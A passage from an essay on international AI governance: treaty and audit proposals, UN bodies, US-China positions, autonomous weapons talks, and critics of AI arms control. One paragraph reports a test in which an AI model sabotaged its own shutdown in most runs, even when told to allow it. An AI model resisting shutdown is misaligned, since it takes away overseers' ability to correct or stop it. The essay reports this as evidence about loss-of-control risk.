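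An inspectorate could start from existing national institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a network already exists but excludes China. No government has yet given foreign officials the power to halt AI development at one of its companies. A body that could only publish its findings would be much easier to create.

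Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare these approaches with an international monopoly, in which one joint body would control the most advanced AI. They conclude that it is too early to tell which arrangement is most feasible, but that some preparatory steps would be useful for all of them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel writes an annual report that summarises evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the first two sessions of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can impose rules. They could still help states reach a shared view of the danger,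 as the Montreal negotiators had, if American officials take the panel seriously despite their country's vote against it.

China prefers institutions with wide membership. It sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The proposal combined technology sharing with common rules. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it offers members access to technology, but it does not require them to give up anything comparable to nuclear weapons. Dodge and Hochberg, who still called it a "bid" in July 2026, see it as an attempt to write the rules and spread Western technology to China's friends. Even if they are right, it could appeal to countries that want AI and cannot afford it. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)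 suggests that the two powers were moving further apart on governance.

Governments are handling military AI separately. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, they agreed to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. Other governments could then negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

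Governments can use more than one form of agreement. For climate change, Barrett recommends separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries, because a treaty that combines everything is only as strong as its weakest means of enforcement. A Taipei Times (2024) article he co-wrote adds that each agreement should tie obligations to trade access and help poorer countries with the cost. For AI, a large group of countries could agree to keep models from helping to make biological weapons, while the few with frontier laboratories negotiated limits on training. A deadlock over training would then not delay the wider agreement.

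### Martin and Kelly's proposal

In November 2026 the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part case for an agreement in the online journal Just Security. In the first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

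Under such a model, a company might have to report a large training run before starting it, run certain tests before using the model internally, and get an auditor's approval before releasing it. Each step would leave records that inspectors could check. But a company could follow every step and still produce a dangerous system, because nobody has tests that reliably find every danger. Both countries would also have to trust the auditors. Few Americans would accept a Chinese auditor who depended on the Communist Party, and Chinese officials could object to an American auditing firm with ties to US intelligence agencies.

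Whether the claim about rationality holds depends on the payoffs. In the earlier two-state model, it held unconditionally only when each state would bear a large share of the harm. With a moderate share, each state also had to trust its rival to hold back, which audits can make possible. With a small share, the agreement would also need a penalty, such as a trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's.

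Other writers stress how little time governments have. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work in response to AI companies' own warnings. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than states can write regulations. That speed is a reason to regulate companies' procedures, because governments could apply the same rules to new models without renegotiating a treaty each time.

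### The case against AI arms control

Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject any such treaty with China. They argue mainly that the two sides would not comply equally. American courts and regulators would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that China is behind in chips and the most advanced models, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

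The Soviet germ weapons programme is good evidence for this view, but the treaty it violated had no inspectors. The INF Treaty had them and worked better, though it also gives the critics some support, because the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and did not withdraw until 2019. An AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines for responding to violations. The argument about China's position is weaker. If both countries really stopped, the United States would keep its lead, so China would gain only by cheating without being caught.

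Dodge and Hochberg also call AI arms control a category error. Negotiators can count missiles, but the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. They propose that the United States and its allies instead deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs to AI, including chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people.

Most proposed treaties would also monitor those inputs. If officials can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can use the same records to verify a limit. Without such tracing, chips will get past export controls too, as Dodge and Hochberg admit already happens. They mention a review of public documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's consent, but the United States can't use them to learn what China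 does with the chips it already has or makes for itself.

Their warning about sharing technology has a stronger historical basis. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which helped other countries develop civilian nuclear energy, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of that, so the treaty is not the only reason. For AI, the Indian case is a reason to offer access to models that the supplier can cut off, and to be much more careful about sharing weights and chips.

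Their case is least convincing on loss of control. They describe a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI agents may act to protect themselves, yet they recommend going "as quickly as possible". Denying chips to China would not prevent an American system from escaping human control.

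Lewis doubts that an agreement is feasible but does not rule one out in principle. He thinks governments must first see the same danger and agree that they need to act on it. The Cuban missile crisis brought them to that point on nuclear weapons, helped by leaders' memories of the Second World War. He writes that China worries about the military use of AI but seems to believe it can manage the risk without a pause. Lewis would keep the number of participants small, start outside the United Nations, and not let companies negotiate as equals with states. He also warns that China may negotiate to hold the United States back. In talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

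Since Lewis wrote in August, the two governments have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. This weakens his claim that China is unwilling to talk seriously, but it does not show that either government would accept a limit. His preference for a small group fits the history of the test ban, but states outside the group that first pushed for action on CFCs helped shape the Montreal Protocol. Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Venezuela had a large part in the negotiations that produced its special terms for developing countries. This suggests that a few powers could write the first draft of an AI agreement, but would need to let other states change it before expecting them to join.

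President Trump objects to global regulation of AI in principle. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because a limit strict enough to reduce the danger could also delay medical research and economic growth, and an international body might be slow to correct a bad rule.

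A government that dislikes regulation may still sign a treaty. President Reagan also disliked regulation, but his administration signed the Montreal Protocol after American studies found that the benefits to the United States far exceeded the costs. No study of AI is nearly as clear. Trump's position leaves more room for a deal with Xi than for a UN regulator. Such a deal could begin with the tests that companies run before release, which Bessent has said he wants to discuss with China.
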